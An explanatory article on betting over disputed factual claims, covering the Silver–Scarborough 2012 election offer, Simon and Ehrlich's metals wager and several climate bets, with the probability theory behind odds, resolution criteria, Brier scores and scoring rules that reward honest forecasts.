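# Betting on disputed factual claims: how the bets are built, what the odds reveal, and why people decline them

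## What it means to bet on a disputed claim

A bet on a disputed claim is an agreement between people who disagree about a matter of fact. They settle in advance what would prove each of them right, and whoever turns out to be wrong pays the other or a charity. Scientists, economists and journalists have made such bets on global temperature, commodity prices, elections and what computers will be able to do by a given year. The person who offers the bet is the proposer, and the person who receives it is the target. One of the two is often a challenger, someone who publicly disputes an accepted finding or a prominent forecast. Onlookers usually care less about the money than about what they may learn from a person's willingness to risk it.

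### An offer on the 2012 election

In the last week of the 2012 US presidential campaign, Nate Silver, a statistician who ran the forecasting blog FiveThirtyEight at the New York Times, put Barack Obama's chance of re-election at 79%. Joe Scarborough, a former Republican congressman who hosted a morning show on MSNBC, thought such numbers were absurd. In a clip replayed on WNYC's *Forecasting Tuesday*, he said Obama's own campaign thought it had "a 50.1% chance of winning", and that anyone who called the race anything but a toss-up was an ideologue.

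On 1 November Silver offered Scarborough a bet on Twitter in which Scarborough would give $1,000 to the American Red Cross if Obama won, and Silver would do so if Mitt Romney won. According to the International Business Times, Scarborough suggested that both men immediately give $1,000 to help the victims of Hurricane Sandy, without accepting or declining the bet. Silver raised the bet to $2,000, and Scarborough suggested that they each give $2,000 instead. Later that day, HuffPost (2012) reported, Scarborough agreed to donate $1,000 after a reader offered to match it.

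Scarborough never took the bet, though later accounts disagree. After Obama's victory, another HuffPost report (2012) said Scarborough had lost "their election bet", while University of Chicago Magazine's *Silver mettle* reports that he refused it and that Silver gave $1,000 to charity. The tweets are consistent with a refusal. Scarborough still made a donation in Silver's name after the election, much as he would have if he had lost a bet, and Salon's *Joe Scarborough to Nate Silver* (2012) quotes his apology for "leaning in too hard".

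Silver told WNYC that Scarborough was "ducking the question". Whether he was depends on the terms.

### Odds and the break-even probability

A bettor's stake is what they lose if the bet goes against them, and the odds are the ratio of the two stakes. Someone who risks $30 to win $10 gives odds of 3:1. If they make that bet four times and win three, they collect $30 and lose $30, so they need at least a 75% chance of winning to avoid losing money on average. This break-even probability is the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes, here 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. The other bettor risks $10 to win $30 and needs only a 25% chance.

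Silver offered equal stakes, so each man needed a better than 50% chance of winning to expect a gain. Silver put Obama's chances at 79%, while Scarborough, if he meant what he said, thought the race was a toss-up. If a payment by the other man to the Red Cross counts as a gain, someone betting against Obama expects to gain nothing if he gives Obama exactly a 50% chance, and to lose $2 if he gives him 50.1%. If only the bettor's own money counts, the bet looks worse, because a charity bet can cost him money but never earn him any. Someone who sincerely believed the race was a toss-up had no financial reason to accept, so Scarborough's evasion is poor evidence that he was bluffing.

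Silver could have offered Scarborough better odds by staking $2,000 against Scarborough's $1,000. Silver would still have expected to gain $370 on his own forecast, and someone who believed the outcome was a toss-up would have expected to gain $500 by taking the other side. It would have been hard to justify declining that offer. Silver instead doubled both stakes, which left the odds unchanged.

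### The public editor's objection and the "tax on bullshit"

Margaret Sullivan, then the Times's public editor, whose job was to criticise the paper on its readers' behalf, objected to the offer the same day. According to Mediaite's *NY Times' Public Editor Deems Nate Silver's Wager On Obama Win 'Inappropriate'*, she accepted Silver's statistical point that a candidate can have a high chance of winning even when the popular vote is close. But she thought the wager was inappropriate for a Times journalist and would help critics who wanted to paint Silver "as a partisan who is trying to sway the outcome". Silver told her the offer was "half playful and half serious" and that he stood to gain nothing from it.

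Press critics disagreed about Sullivan's position. In *Score This One for Nate Silver* (2012), Rieder found her "way off base", while CJR's *Audit Notes* (2012) thought her "probably right on the narrow point". The worry persists now that reporters can trade on prediction markets, exchanges whose contracts pay out if a given event happens. In June 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica changed its code of ethics to address them. Its standards editor explained in *Why We Changed Our Code of Ethics to Address Prediction Markets* (Sorbara, 2026) that the newsroom feared readers might assume journalists were making money from the news.

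The economist Alex Tabarrok answered Sullivan in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He took her to mean that a bet gives the forecaster an interest in who wins, and replied that it need not. A forecaster who believes his own number should accept either side of a modest bet at the odds the number implies, which for 79% are 79 to 21, or a little under 4:1. A coin toss could decide which side he gets. Tabarrok wanted the Times to go further and bet part of Silver's salary in a blind trust. The paper would choose the side at random and not tell Silver which it was until after the election. Silver would then have no reason to root for either candidate, and Tabarrok argued that he would still have a strong reason to care about accuracy.

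The first half of that is right, but the second half is doubtful. Suppose the model gives Obama a 79% chance when the true chance is 60%, and the two stakes add up to $100. The Obama side stakes $79 and gets back $60 on average, so it loses $19. The Romney side stakes $21 and gets back $40 on average, so it gains $19. If a coin toss decides which side Silver takes, he averages zero, as he would with a perfect forecast. With the total stakes fixed, a more accurate forecast makes his pay less erratic but no higher on average. For a bad forecast to lose him money on average, his opponent must be allowed to see the odds before choosing a side.

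Tabarrok's more famous claim holds up better. He wrote that a bet "costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter", and so a willingness to bet signals honest belief. Suppose two pundits both say Obama has a 79% chance of winning, but one privately thinks the race is a toss-up. If each risks $30 to win $10, the honest pundit expects to gain $1.60 and the other expects to lose $10. That expected loss is the tax on claiming more than he believes. The tax depends on the odds, however, and at equal stakes he would expect to break even.

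Tabarrok's co-blogger Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks scholars should be ashamed not to bet on their public views, replied at Econlib that such a duty taxes thinking out loud only when the thinker refuses to back down under constructive criticism. That reply works if people can easily retract what they say, but someone who expects to be held to a passing remark may prefer not to make it.

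### Betting as a measure of belief

The idea that a bet tests conviction goes back at least to Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), which calls betting the "usual touchstone" for telling firm belief from mere persuasion (A824/B852 in the standard page numbering). Kant describes a man who talks as if he could not be wrong until a bet "disconcerts him". The man will stake one ducat but not ten, and when he imagines staking the happiness of his whole life, he discovers that his belief "does not reach so far". Kant concluded that practical belief, the kind a doctor acts on when treating an uncertain diagnosis, comes in degrees. Caplan wrote in Econlib's *Kant on Betting* (2014) that the passage raised his opinion of Kant.

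Kant varies the stake but not the odds, so a man may refuse to bet ten ducats either because he doubts his claim or because he cannot spare the money. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working independently, measured belief by the odds rather than the size of the stake. "Truth and Probability", which Ramsey wrote in 1926, treats a degree of belief as how far someone is prepared to act on it. The old way to measure it, he wrote, is to propose a bet and find the lowest odds the person will accept.

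*On the Probability Concept* (De Finetti, 1933) describes a bet that pays 100 lire if some event happens. A person who would as readily buy the bet as sell it at 30 lire has a "betting ratio" of 0.30 for that event. This ratio is the break-even probability. For example, someone who pays 75 lire for the bet risks 75 to win 25, at 3:1, and breaks even on average if the event has a probability of 0.75.

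Being willing to trade either way keeps a person honest. In *The subjective theory* (2000), the philosopher Donald Gillies explains why with the example of a psychologist, Ms A, who wants to measure the belief of a Mr B. Mr B names his price first, and Ms A then decides how much to bet and on which side. He would name a low price if he knew he would be buying and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he does not know, only naming his real opinion protects him in both cases. Tabarrok's blind trust has no opponent in Ms A's role.

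De Finetti then asked which sets of betting ratios a sensible person could hold at once. Suppose someone prices a win, a draw and a loss in the same match at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. An opponent can buy all three bets for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever happens. If the prices add up to 1.10, the opponent can sell all three and again profit for certain. Only prices that add up to 1 prevent this, and Ramsey and de Finetti used arguments of this sort to derive the ordinary rules of probability. The rules exclude contradictory prices but allow mistaken ones, so a man who gave Romney a 99% chance and Obama 1% was still coherent.

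Ramsey thought the method "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy betting while others dislike it. Small stakes avoid the first problem but introduce what he called "the new factor of reluctance to bother about trifles". He also warned that proposing a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure, just as introducing an electric charge to measure a field may disturb the field. For example, Kant's boaster discovers his doubts only when somebody asks him to stake ten ducats, so the wager doesn't show how confident he was a minute earlier.

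### Three jobs for one bet

Ramsey's disturbance is a defect for a psychologist who wants to record an opinion, but it is the aim for someone who wants people to think harder. Much of the disagreement over betting comes from expecting one bet to serve different purposes. A bet may make a claim precise, show how strongly a person believes it, or, if repeated often enough, reward whoever is more accurate, but a bet that does one of these may not do the others.

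A claim has to be stated precisely before people can bet on it. In reply to Tabarrok, Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* asked how his plan would work for columnists who write that Obama can win "if he makes the case for activist government". If Obama loses, the columnist can say that Obama made the case badly. The magazine suggested, not very seriously, that the Times footnote every prediction with "clear conditions and firm odds". Silver's offer needed little clarification because everyone already knew what winning an election meant. Other claims can't be given workable conditions at all. Kant said he would stake everything he had on the existence of life on another planet, but only if experience could settle the question. Gillies denies that betting can measure belief in a universal scientific law, because no finite number of observations proves such a law and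 a bet in its favour would therefore never pay out.

The usual rule for judging strength of belief, as stated on the online forum LessWrong, where members customarily bet with one another, is that people should accept a bet that their stated belief makes profitable or revise the belief until it no longer does. The forum allows exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay, and sincere people have other reasons to decline. An accepted bet can also give a false impression of what someone believes. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok discusses a fellow blogger whose bets revealed nothing about his beliefs because he had arranged them so that he could not lose. Tabarrok thinks this is rare because most personal bets cannot be hedged elsewhere. For example, he once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a particular question, and he had no way to offset that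 bet. Even an unhedged bet sets only a lower limit on the bettor's confidence. A person who gives 3:1 odds in the hope of profit thinks the chance of winning is above 75%, but may think it is 76% or 99%.

Calibration measures a forecaster's accuracy over time. If she is well calibrated, the things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Silver explained his own number this way, saying that an American football team that leads by a field goal with three minutes left wins 79% of the time (quoted in The Dish's *The Election Could Go Either Way, Ctd*, 2012). There are many such games, but the 2012 election happened only once, so its result can't show whether Silver's 79% was well calibrated. Obama's victory favours Silver's forecast over a toss-up only slightly, because the forecast made it 1.58 times as probable (0.79 / 0.50). A Romney victory would not have refuted the forecast either.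 Silver told WNYC before the vote something to the effect of "I guarantee you we're gonna be wrong" sooner or later, and said the difference was that he told people how often.

Forecasters commonly score themselves with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table compares Silver's 79% with a toss-up and with a reckless 99%.

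| Stated chance of the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average over 100 events, 79 of which happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 79% | 0.044 | 0.624 | 0.166 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.206 |

After one Obama victory, the reckless forecaster has the best score of the three. The 79% forecaster can take the lead only over a series of events. Silver also called all fifty states correctly in 2012, but those calls were far fewer than fifty separate tests, because most states were never in doubt and polling errors tend to go in the same direction in many states at once.

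The science blogger Razib Khan bet on the same election. In *Nate Silver will tax your crap!* (Khan, 2012), he describes pestering people who doubted the polls to bet against him and finding few takers. One taker staked $50 against Khan's $50 that Silver would call fewer than 48 states correctly. Khan called his confidence "modest, at best" but reckoned that he should come out ahead over enough wagers. Coming out ahead would show that he knew more than the people who bet against him, but not that he was well calibrated. The record of an equal-stakes bet is the same whether he thought his chance of winning was 55% or 95%, and nobody can calculate his Brier score without those probabilities.

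## Turning a disagreement into a measurement

People who disagree about whether resources are running out or the planet is warming have more to settle before they can bet than Silver and Scarborough did, because winning an election was already defined. They need a quantity to measure, a source of data, a baseline for comparison, a threshold that separates winning from losing, and a time window. They may also want a dead band, a range of outcomes in which the bet is a draw. Together these choices make up the resolution criterion, the written rule that decides who has won. Changing any one of them can change the winner. Even a rule that produces a clear winner can do little to settle the original dispute.

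### The quantity

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether population growth was exhausting the planet's resources. Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, expected growing demand to make raw materials scarcer and more expensive. Simon expected people to respond to high prices by using less, finding new supplies and inventing substitutes, bringing prices back down. Since they had no direct measure of scarcity, they bet on prices. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), Simon let Ehrlich choose the materials, and Ehrlich picked $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

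The bet ran for ten years from 29 September 1980. According to Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Simon would pay Ehrlich any increase in the inflation-adjusted price of the metals, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any decrease. Ehrlich could therefore lose no more than the value of the basket, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. All five metals became cheaper, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight*, mention a clause that voided the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. American troops were in Saudi Arabia by then, but the war with Iraq did not begin until the following January.

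Accounts of the bet differ on how far prices fell. Our World in Data treats the $576 as the drop in the value of a $1,000 basket, which implies a 58% fall, while Pooley and Tupy put the real fall at 36%. The figures agree if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. A 36.5% fall on $1,000 is $365 in 1980 dollars, or roughly $576 in 1990 dollars, because US consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade. If a bet's criterion mentions inflation, the terms should also specify which year's money the loser pays in.

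Metal prices are a poor measure of scarcity over ten years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, list other influences on them, including recessions, cartels, speculation and political upheaval in mining countries. Pooley and Tupy object to inflation-adjusted prices for a different reason. They think a resource becomes more abundant when people can buy it with less work, so they divide its price by the hourly wage. That measure favours Simon, because wages have risen faster than consumer prices. Ehrlich's choice of metals was also odd, since much of his work concerned food.

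A useful quantity to bet on is one that the two sides expect to behave differently. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on a list of environmental trends. According to Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, the list included whether 2002–2004 would be warmer than 1992–1994 and whether the atmosphere would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994. Simon rejected the bet and preferred measures of human welfare. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure, but a rise would not have settled their argument, because someone who expects human life to keep improving can also expect carbon dioxide to rise.

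### The data source

Research groups estimate global temperature by combining thousands of local readings in different ways. In early 2008 the BBC radio programme *More or Less* arranged a £100 bet between David Whitehouse, an astrophysicist and former BBC science correspondent, and the climate scientist James Annan. Whitehouse would win if no year up to 2011 set a new record in HadCRUT3, a British dataset in which 1998 was the warmest year. Annan put the chance of a new record at 87.5% (dana1981, 2012, *Lessons from the Whitehouse-Annan Wager*). No record came, and in January 2012 the programme declared Whitehouse the winner.

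Hunt (2012), in *How the BBC's More or Less confused the realities of climate change*, pointed out that HadCRUT3 was the only one of the three main datasets in which 2010 was not at least the joint warmest year. HadCRUT3 left out places with no thermometer readings, many of them in the far north, which was warming fastest. In March 2012, two months after Whitehouse's win, the Met Office and the University of East Anglia released a new version with data from 400 more stations in northern Canada, Russia and the Arctic. Mongabay's *2010 not 1998 warmest year on record* (2012) reported that 2010 was now the warmest year. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2012), in *Updating the CRU and HadCRUT temperature data*, wrote that 1998 and 2010 differed by hundredths of a degree.

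In both American datasets, 2005 was already warmer than 1998 when the bet began, and 2010 was statistically tied with 2005. With either dataset, Annan would have won a bet that some year would beat 1998, but a bet on "a new record" would have ended in an argument about the tie.

The same problem could arise in 2026. James Hansen, a former NASA climate scientist, predicted that 2026 would be the warmest year on record, while Zeke Hausfather, another climate scientist, thought it would probably come second. Hansen meant NASA's data and Hausfather meant an average of several datasets, so both could be right. In Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), Hausfather ran one forecasting model on six datasets. It gave a 65% chance of a record in NASA's dataset, 24% in the one from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and 9% in a Japanese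 one. The forecast temperatures for 2026 are similar across the datasets, but the recorded temperatures for 2024, the warmest year so far, differ.

Careful bettors name the dataset, its version and the date on which they will read it. They can also average several sources. According to Skeptical Science's *A Climate Bet Impossible to Lose*, Rob Honeycutt and the blogger Pierre Gosselin used the average of two satellite records, UAH and RSS, for their bet on whether 2011–2020 would be warmer than 2001–2010. Skeptical Science notes that UAH was warmer at first, but revisions during the bet made RSS warmer. A bet on either record alone would have been more exposed to those revisions. The decade turned out warmer than the one before.

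### The baseline

In 2005 Annan made a larger bet, for $10,000, with Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, solar physicists in Irkutsk. The two physicists believed that solar activity drives global temperature more than greenhouse gases do, according to Mail & Guardian's *Betting on the planet's future* (2005), and they expected the planet to cool. The two sides agreed to compare the average global temperature of 1998–2003 with that of 2012–2017. They chose data from the US National Climatic Data Center, a part of NOAA since renamed, according to DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017).

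Annan won easily, though the physicists did not pay. *Climate bets* (2018) lists the yearly figures as differences from the 1971–2000 average. The first six years averaged +0.30°C and the last six +0.55°C, a rise of 0.25°C. The choice of reference period does not affect the result, because it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

The baseline included 1998, which was unusually hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. Waldman (2018), in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*, wrote that Annan was "essentially fighting with one hand behind his back". The yearly figures suggest the handicap was small. The 1998 figure was +0.39°C, but the next two years were at +0.20°C and +0.18°C, so including 1998 raised the baseline by only 0.02°C. Comparing single years would have been much riskier for Annan.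 He would have lost a bet that 2012 would be warmer than 1998, because 2012 was slightly cooler, at +0.38°C.

### The threshold

Annan needed only a rise of any size to win. In 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman set himself a slightly higher threshold. He bet Caplan and Tabarrok that NOAA's average global temperature for 2015–2029 would exceed the 2000–2014 average by more than 0.05°C. Bauman staked $1,000 against Caplan's $333.33 and another $1,000 against Tabarrok's $200, which gave them odds of 3:1 and 5:1.

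Bauman is far ahead. His website, Standup Economist, lists the average temperature for 2015–2025 as 1.01°C above the 20th-century average, compared with the bet's threshold of 0.68°C. For Caplan and Tabarrok to win, 2026–2029 would have to average about a quarter of a degree below the 20th-century level. In July 2026, Hausfather forecast that 2026 would most likely be the second-warmest year on record and gave 2027 a 91% chance of setting a new record.

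Yet a win for Bauman is, by itself, modest evidence of warming. Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C a decade, roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected in 2007 for the following two decades. Each 15-year average should then be about 0.3°C higher than the one before. If there is instead no trend, the expected difference is zero. Assume that under both hypotheses natural variation adds normally distributed noise to the difference, with a standard deviation of 0.1°C.

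Bauman's threshold of 0.05°C is 2.5 standard deviations below the rise that the warming hypothesis predicts, so he wins about 99% of the time if that hypothesis is true. The threshold is only half a standard deviation above zero, so he still wins about 31% of the time if there is no trend. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If Bauman wins, the ratio is 0.994 / 0.309, or about 3 to 1 in favour of warming. If he loses, it is about 110 to 1 in favour of no trend, because he would lose 69% of the time with no trend and 0.6% of the time with warming.

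If an onlooker starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely, a warm win should raise their probability of warming from 50% to about 76%, and a cool win should cut it to about 1%. Moving the threshold changes how much each outcome shifts that probability.

| Rise needed for a warm win | Chance of a warm win if the world warms by 0.2°C a decade | Chance of a warm win if there is no trend | A warm win favours warming by | A cool win favours no trend by |
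|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0°C | 99.9% | 50% | 2 to 1 | 370 to 1 |
| More than 0.05°C | 99.4% | 31% | 3 to 1 | 110 to 1 |
| More than 0.15°C | 93% | 7% | 14 to 1 | 14 to 1 |

A threshold of 0.15°C, halfway between the two predictions, would have made a win for the warming side much stronger evidence. At that threshold, a person who accepted the warming hypothesis and this amount of noise would still have given Bauman a 93% chance of winning, well above his break-even probabilities of 75% against Caplan and 83% against Tabarrok.

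The measured temperatures are much more informative than a Bauman win alone. The average for 2015–2025 is 0.38°C above the 2000–2014 baseline. If the final difference is also 0.38°C, that figure will be about 1,000 times as probable under the warming hypothesis as under no trend, on the same assumption about noise. The ratio depends heavily on that assumption.

### The time window

A longer bet gives a trend more time to exceed year-to-year variation. At 0.02°C a year, warming added only 0.08°C over the four years of Annan's bet with Whitehouse. A strong El Niño or its cool counterpart, La Niña, can shift a single year's temperature by about 0.2°C. Both 2008 and 2011 were strong La Niña years, so Annan had a reasonable chance of a record only in 2009 and 2010. His loss was therefore weak evidence that warming had stopped.

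Simon and Ehrlich's bet on metals had a similar problem. Simon had originally offered to bet that the cost of raw materials "will not rise in the long run", but their bet lasted only a decade, which is short enough for a recession or a boom to decide the outcome. Nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper in 1990 than in 1980, and both would have shown a rise if the bet had ended in 1989.

Several researchers have replayed the bet over other periods. Kiel and colleagues tested the five metals together over every ten-year window between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 windows, and the decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for him. Our World in Data judged each metal separately over calendar decades and found that each man would have won about half the time. Pooley and Tupy used their wage-based prices, extended the data to 2019, and found that Simon would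 have won a narrow majority of the windows. They then excluded windows that ended when the United States was at war, to match the contract.

| Analysis | Measure | Windows | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Inflation-adjusted price of all five metals | 99 | 38.4% |
| Our World in Data | Inflation-adjusted price of each metal | Calendar decades since 1900 | About half |
| Pooley and Tupy | Price of all five metals in hours of work | 110 | 54.2% |
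| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Price of all five metals in hours of work | 73 | 69.9% |

These percentages are less exact than they look. The windows overlap, so 1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years of price changes, and 109 years of data contain only ten separate decades. Excluding war years also helps Simon for reasons that have little to do with scarcity. Pooley and Tupy count the War on Terror as a war, which removes some of the years after 2000 when Chinese industrial growth was driving up metal prices.

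The long-run record supports Simon more strongly than an even split of decades suggests. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces about 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, yet the inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals have changed little overall. Ehrlich expected much higher demand to cause lasting scarcity. Kirchner finds that Simon would also have been ahead in 1990 on an index of 42 commodities, so his win did not depend on Ehrlich's choice of metals.

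A bet's time window can also be too long to be useful. The Center for Inquiry, an American organisation that promotes science and scepticism, offered to bet that each new 30-year average temperature would be higher than the previous year's. A bet over several decades tests the trend well, but the bettors may not live to see the result, and the more certain the outcome looks, the harder it is to find someone to take the other side.

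### The dead band

When the change is tiny, the winner may depend on measurement error. Honeycutt and Gosselin awarded ties to the side that expected cooling. Hausfather's bet with the weather forecaster Joe Bastardi used a dead band, a range in which neither side wins. Bastardi would buy dinner for each year at least 0.1°C warmer than the 2001–2010 average in the UAH satellite record, and Hausfather would buy dinner for each year at least 0.1°C cooler. After ten years, Hausfather reckoned that Bastardi owed him five dinners.

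In Econlib (2007), Caplan suggested a wider band for bets on warming. One side would win if temperature rose by more than two standard deviations, the other would win if it fell by more than two, and otherwise neither would pay. In the 15-year example above, two standard deviations are 0.2°C. The warm side would then win 84% of the time if the world warmed by 0.2°C a decade and about 2% of the time with no trend, so a warm win would favour warming by about 37 to 1. The drawback is that many bets would end in a draw, 95% of them with no trend and 16% with warming. A draw would still be evidence, favouring no trend by about 6 to 1.

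In *Betting strategies on fluctuations in the transient response of greenhouse warming* (2015), Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues used a much narrower band of 0.02°C on either side of zero. For each year in the historical record, they compared the average temperature of the following 15 years with that of the previous 15. Warming and cooling alternated until about 1910. Warming then won most of the bets until 1940, and cooling or draws were more common until 1970. Since then, a bet on warming would have won every year.

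Their explanation is that natural variation can push a 15-year trend up or down by roughly 0.01°C a year. Greenhouse gases added almost nothing to these trends in the first half of the record, but by the end they were adding about as much as natural variation could offset. A 15-year cooling trend now requires an unusually large natural swing.

The unbroken run of wins since 1970 contains fewer separate tests than it appears to. The last bet they could score was for about 2000, and the bets from 1970 to 2000 use only four separate 15-year blocks of data. Four blocks in random order would run from coolest to warmest one time in 24. The years since 2015 make up most of a fifth block, which is warmer again so far, and five blocks would fall in that order by chance one time in 120.

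Risbey and colleagues also ran a contest between five simple rules for predicting the next 15-year average. The rule that came closest won that year's bet. Two of the rules imitated people who cherry-pick, by searching the past 6 to 15 years for the warmest or coolest trend and extending it. They made no bet in years when they found no trend in the right direction.

| Rule | Prediction for the next 15 years | Bets won |
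|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The same average as the past 15 years | 43 of 120 |
| Trend | The trend of the past 15 years continues | 30 of 120 |
| Warm cherry-picking | The warmest recent trend continues | 28 of 107 |
| Long-term | A heavily smoothed trend continues | 17 of 120 |
| Cool cherry-picking | The coolest recent trend continues | 2 of 73 |

Persistence won most often overall but has not won since 1970. Warm cherry-picking won almost as often as the plain trend rule, although the two cherry-picking rules had the largest average errors. An extreme forecast can win whenever temperature moves sharply in its direction, and a count of wins doesn't include the size of its misses the rest of the time. The average of 109 climate model runs had a much smaller error than any of the five rules and won most of the bets when the researchers entered it in the contest. The comparison was not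 quite fair, because the models had information about later greenhouse gas levels and volcanic eruptions that no bettor would have had.

### Armstrong's monthly score

In 2007 J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School, challenged Al Gore to a ten-year bet on climate forecasts. HuffPost's *Betting on climate* describes the original terms as annual forecasts for ten weather stations, made one to ten years ahead and scored by average absolute error. Temperatures at a single station are noisy, which makes a global trend harder to detect. When Caplan questioned the design, Armstrong replied in Econlib (2007) that the bet was "about the size of the forecast errors, not about direction", and conceded that there were better ways to design such a competition.

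Gore declined, but Armstrong kept score of an imaginary bet on simpler terms. He forecast no change in temperature and assigned Gore a rise of 3°C a century. *A friendly bet on global warming* describes that rise as the IPCC's commonly adopted forecast. Each month, the forecast closer to the UAH satellite reading won. Moyhu (2018) objected that the IPCC had made no such forecast for that decade. It had projected about 0.2°C a decade, not 0.3°C, and its projection was for temperatures at the planet's surface, whereas the satellites measure the air above it.

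The wrong forecast made the bet much harder for Gore to win. With a forecast of 0.3°C a decade, a reading at the end of ten years had to be more than 0.15°C above the starting level to count for Gore. If temperature rose by exactly the 0.2°C that the IPCC projected, it would exceed that threshold by only 0.05°C, and a modest natural dip could make Armstrong the winner for that month. A forecast of 0.2°C would have set the threshold at 0.10°C and doubled the margin.

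Scoring by the month made matters worse. After one year the two forecasts differed by only 0.03°C, so the early months were decided mostly by chance, yet each counted as much as a month at the end of the decade. Neighbouring months also tend to be warm or cool together, so one long cool spell could decide many of them. Armstrong had put his chance of winning at somewhat less than 70%. After five years his forecast had been closer in 40 of 60 months.

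By the end of 2017 the forecast of no change was still ahead on the total count but not over the last two years, according to Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says*, and Armstrong declared a moral victory. In *Don't climate bet against the house*, Gavin Schmidt (2021) calculated that the satellite record showed warming of more than 0.3°C a decade between 2007 and 2020, faster than even the inflated forecast Armstrong had assigned to Gore. Yet the forecast of no change was still narrowly ahead on the monthly score.

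## Setting the odds and the size of the stakes

Two people who have agreed how to decide a bet still have to agree on a price. They can treat the bet as a claim that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, like de Finetti's 100-lire bet. The buyer bets on the event and the seller bets against it, and the price in cents equals the buyer's break-even probability in per cent.

### The acceptable range

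Suppose A thinks an event is 80% likely and B thinks it is 30% likely. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens is worth 80 cents to A and 30 cents to B, so both would accept any price in between (the acceptable range). Their expected gains total 50 cents at every price in this range, and the price only determines how they divide it. At 80 cents B expects the whole gain, and at 55 cents each expects 25 cents. These expectations can't both be right, because whatever one wins the other loses.

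Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, call a bet priced at the midpoint of the two people's estimates "a gentleman's bet". The person whose estimate is closer to the true chance gains on average. For example, if the true chance is 60%, and A's estimate is 20 points off while B's is 30 points off, A gains an average of 5 cents per claim.

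Silver's equal-stakes offer to Scarborough set the price at 50 cents, the bottom of a range that went up to 79 cents, so Silver would have had all the expected gain. At the midpoint of 64.5 cents, Silver would have staked about $1,800 against Scarborough's $1,000. A bettor can also accept more than one price. Bauman gave Caplan 3:1 and Tabarrok 5:1 on the same temperatures and expected to profit from both.

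Fixed odds prevent some people who disagree from betting against each other. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* describes this problem at Long Bets, a website where people bet for charity at equal stakes. If one user thinks a prediction is 60% likely to come true and another is certain of it, they can't bet against each other, because at equal stakes both would want to bet that it will come true.

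### Side bets that reward honesty

Splitting the difference gives people a reason to lie. If B states his 30% first, A can pretend to believe 40%. The midpoint falls to 35 cents, and A now expects to gain 45 cents per claim instead of 25. B still expects to gain 5 cents, so he has no reason to be suspicious. Aldous and Bruss concede in a footnote that someone who was not a gentleman might consider lying this way.

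A scoring rule removes the temptation by making the size of the bet depend on the stated probabilities. A states a probability p and B states q. Once they know the outcome, B pays A

k[(x − q)² − (x − p)²]

where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and k sets the scale. If the amount is negative, A pays B. The two squared terms are Brier scores for a single event, so the person with the worse score pays the difference.

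With p = 0.8, q = 0.3 and k = $100, A receives $45 if the event happens and pays $55 if it does not, the same as buying 100 claims at 55 cents each. In general, the formula equals 2k(p − q)[x − (p + q)/2], so A buys 2k(p − q) claims at the midpoint price. The stakes therefore grow with the disagreement. If B had said 70%, A would have bought only 20 claims at 75 cents each, risking $15 to win $5.

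A's expected gain is highest when she states her real belief. If that belief is a, her expected gain from stating p is k[(a − q)² − (a − p)²]. She can't control the first term, and the second, which is subtracted, is smallest when p = a. The table shows what happens if she believes 80% but states something else.

| Probability A states | A receives if it happens | A pays if it does not | A's expected gain |
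|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $13 | $7 | $9 |
| 60% | $33 | $27 | $21 |
| 80% | $45 | $55 | $25 |
| 90% | $48 | $72 | $24 |
| 100% | $49 | $91 | $21 |

Understating her belief gets A a better price on far fewer claims, while overstating it gets her more claims at a worse price.

*Even Odds*, a post on LessWrong, derives this bet by requiring that neither person expect to gain by lying and that both expect the same profit. One commenter summarized the bet as "Each puts in the square of their surprise, then swap." *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to groups in which each member chooses a maximum loss. Its proof that members do best by being honest assumes that they do not change their minds when they see what others bet.

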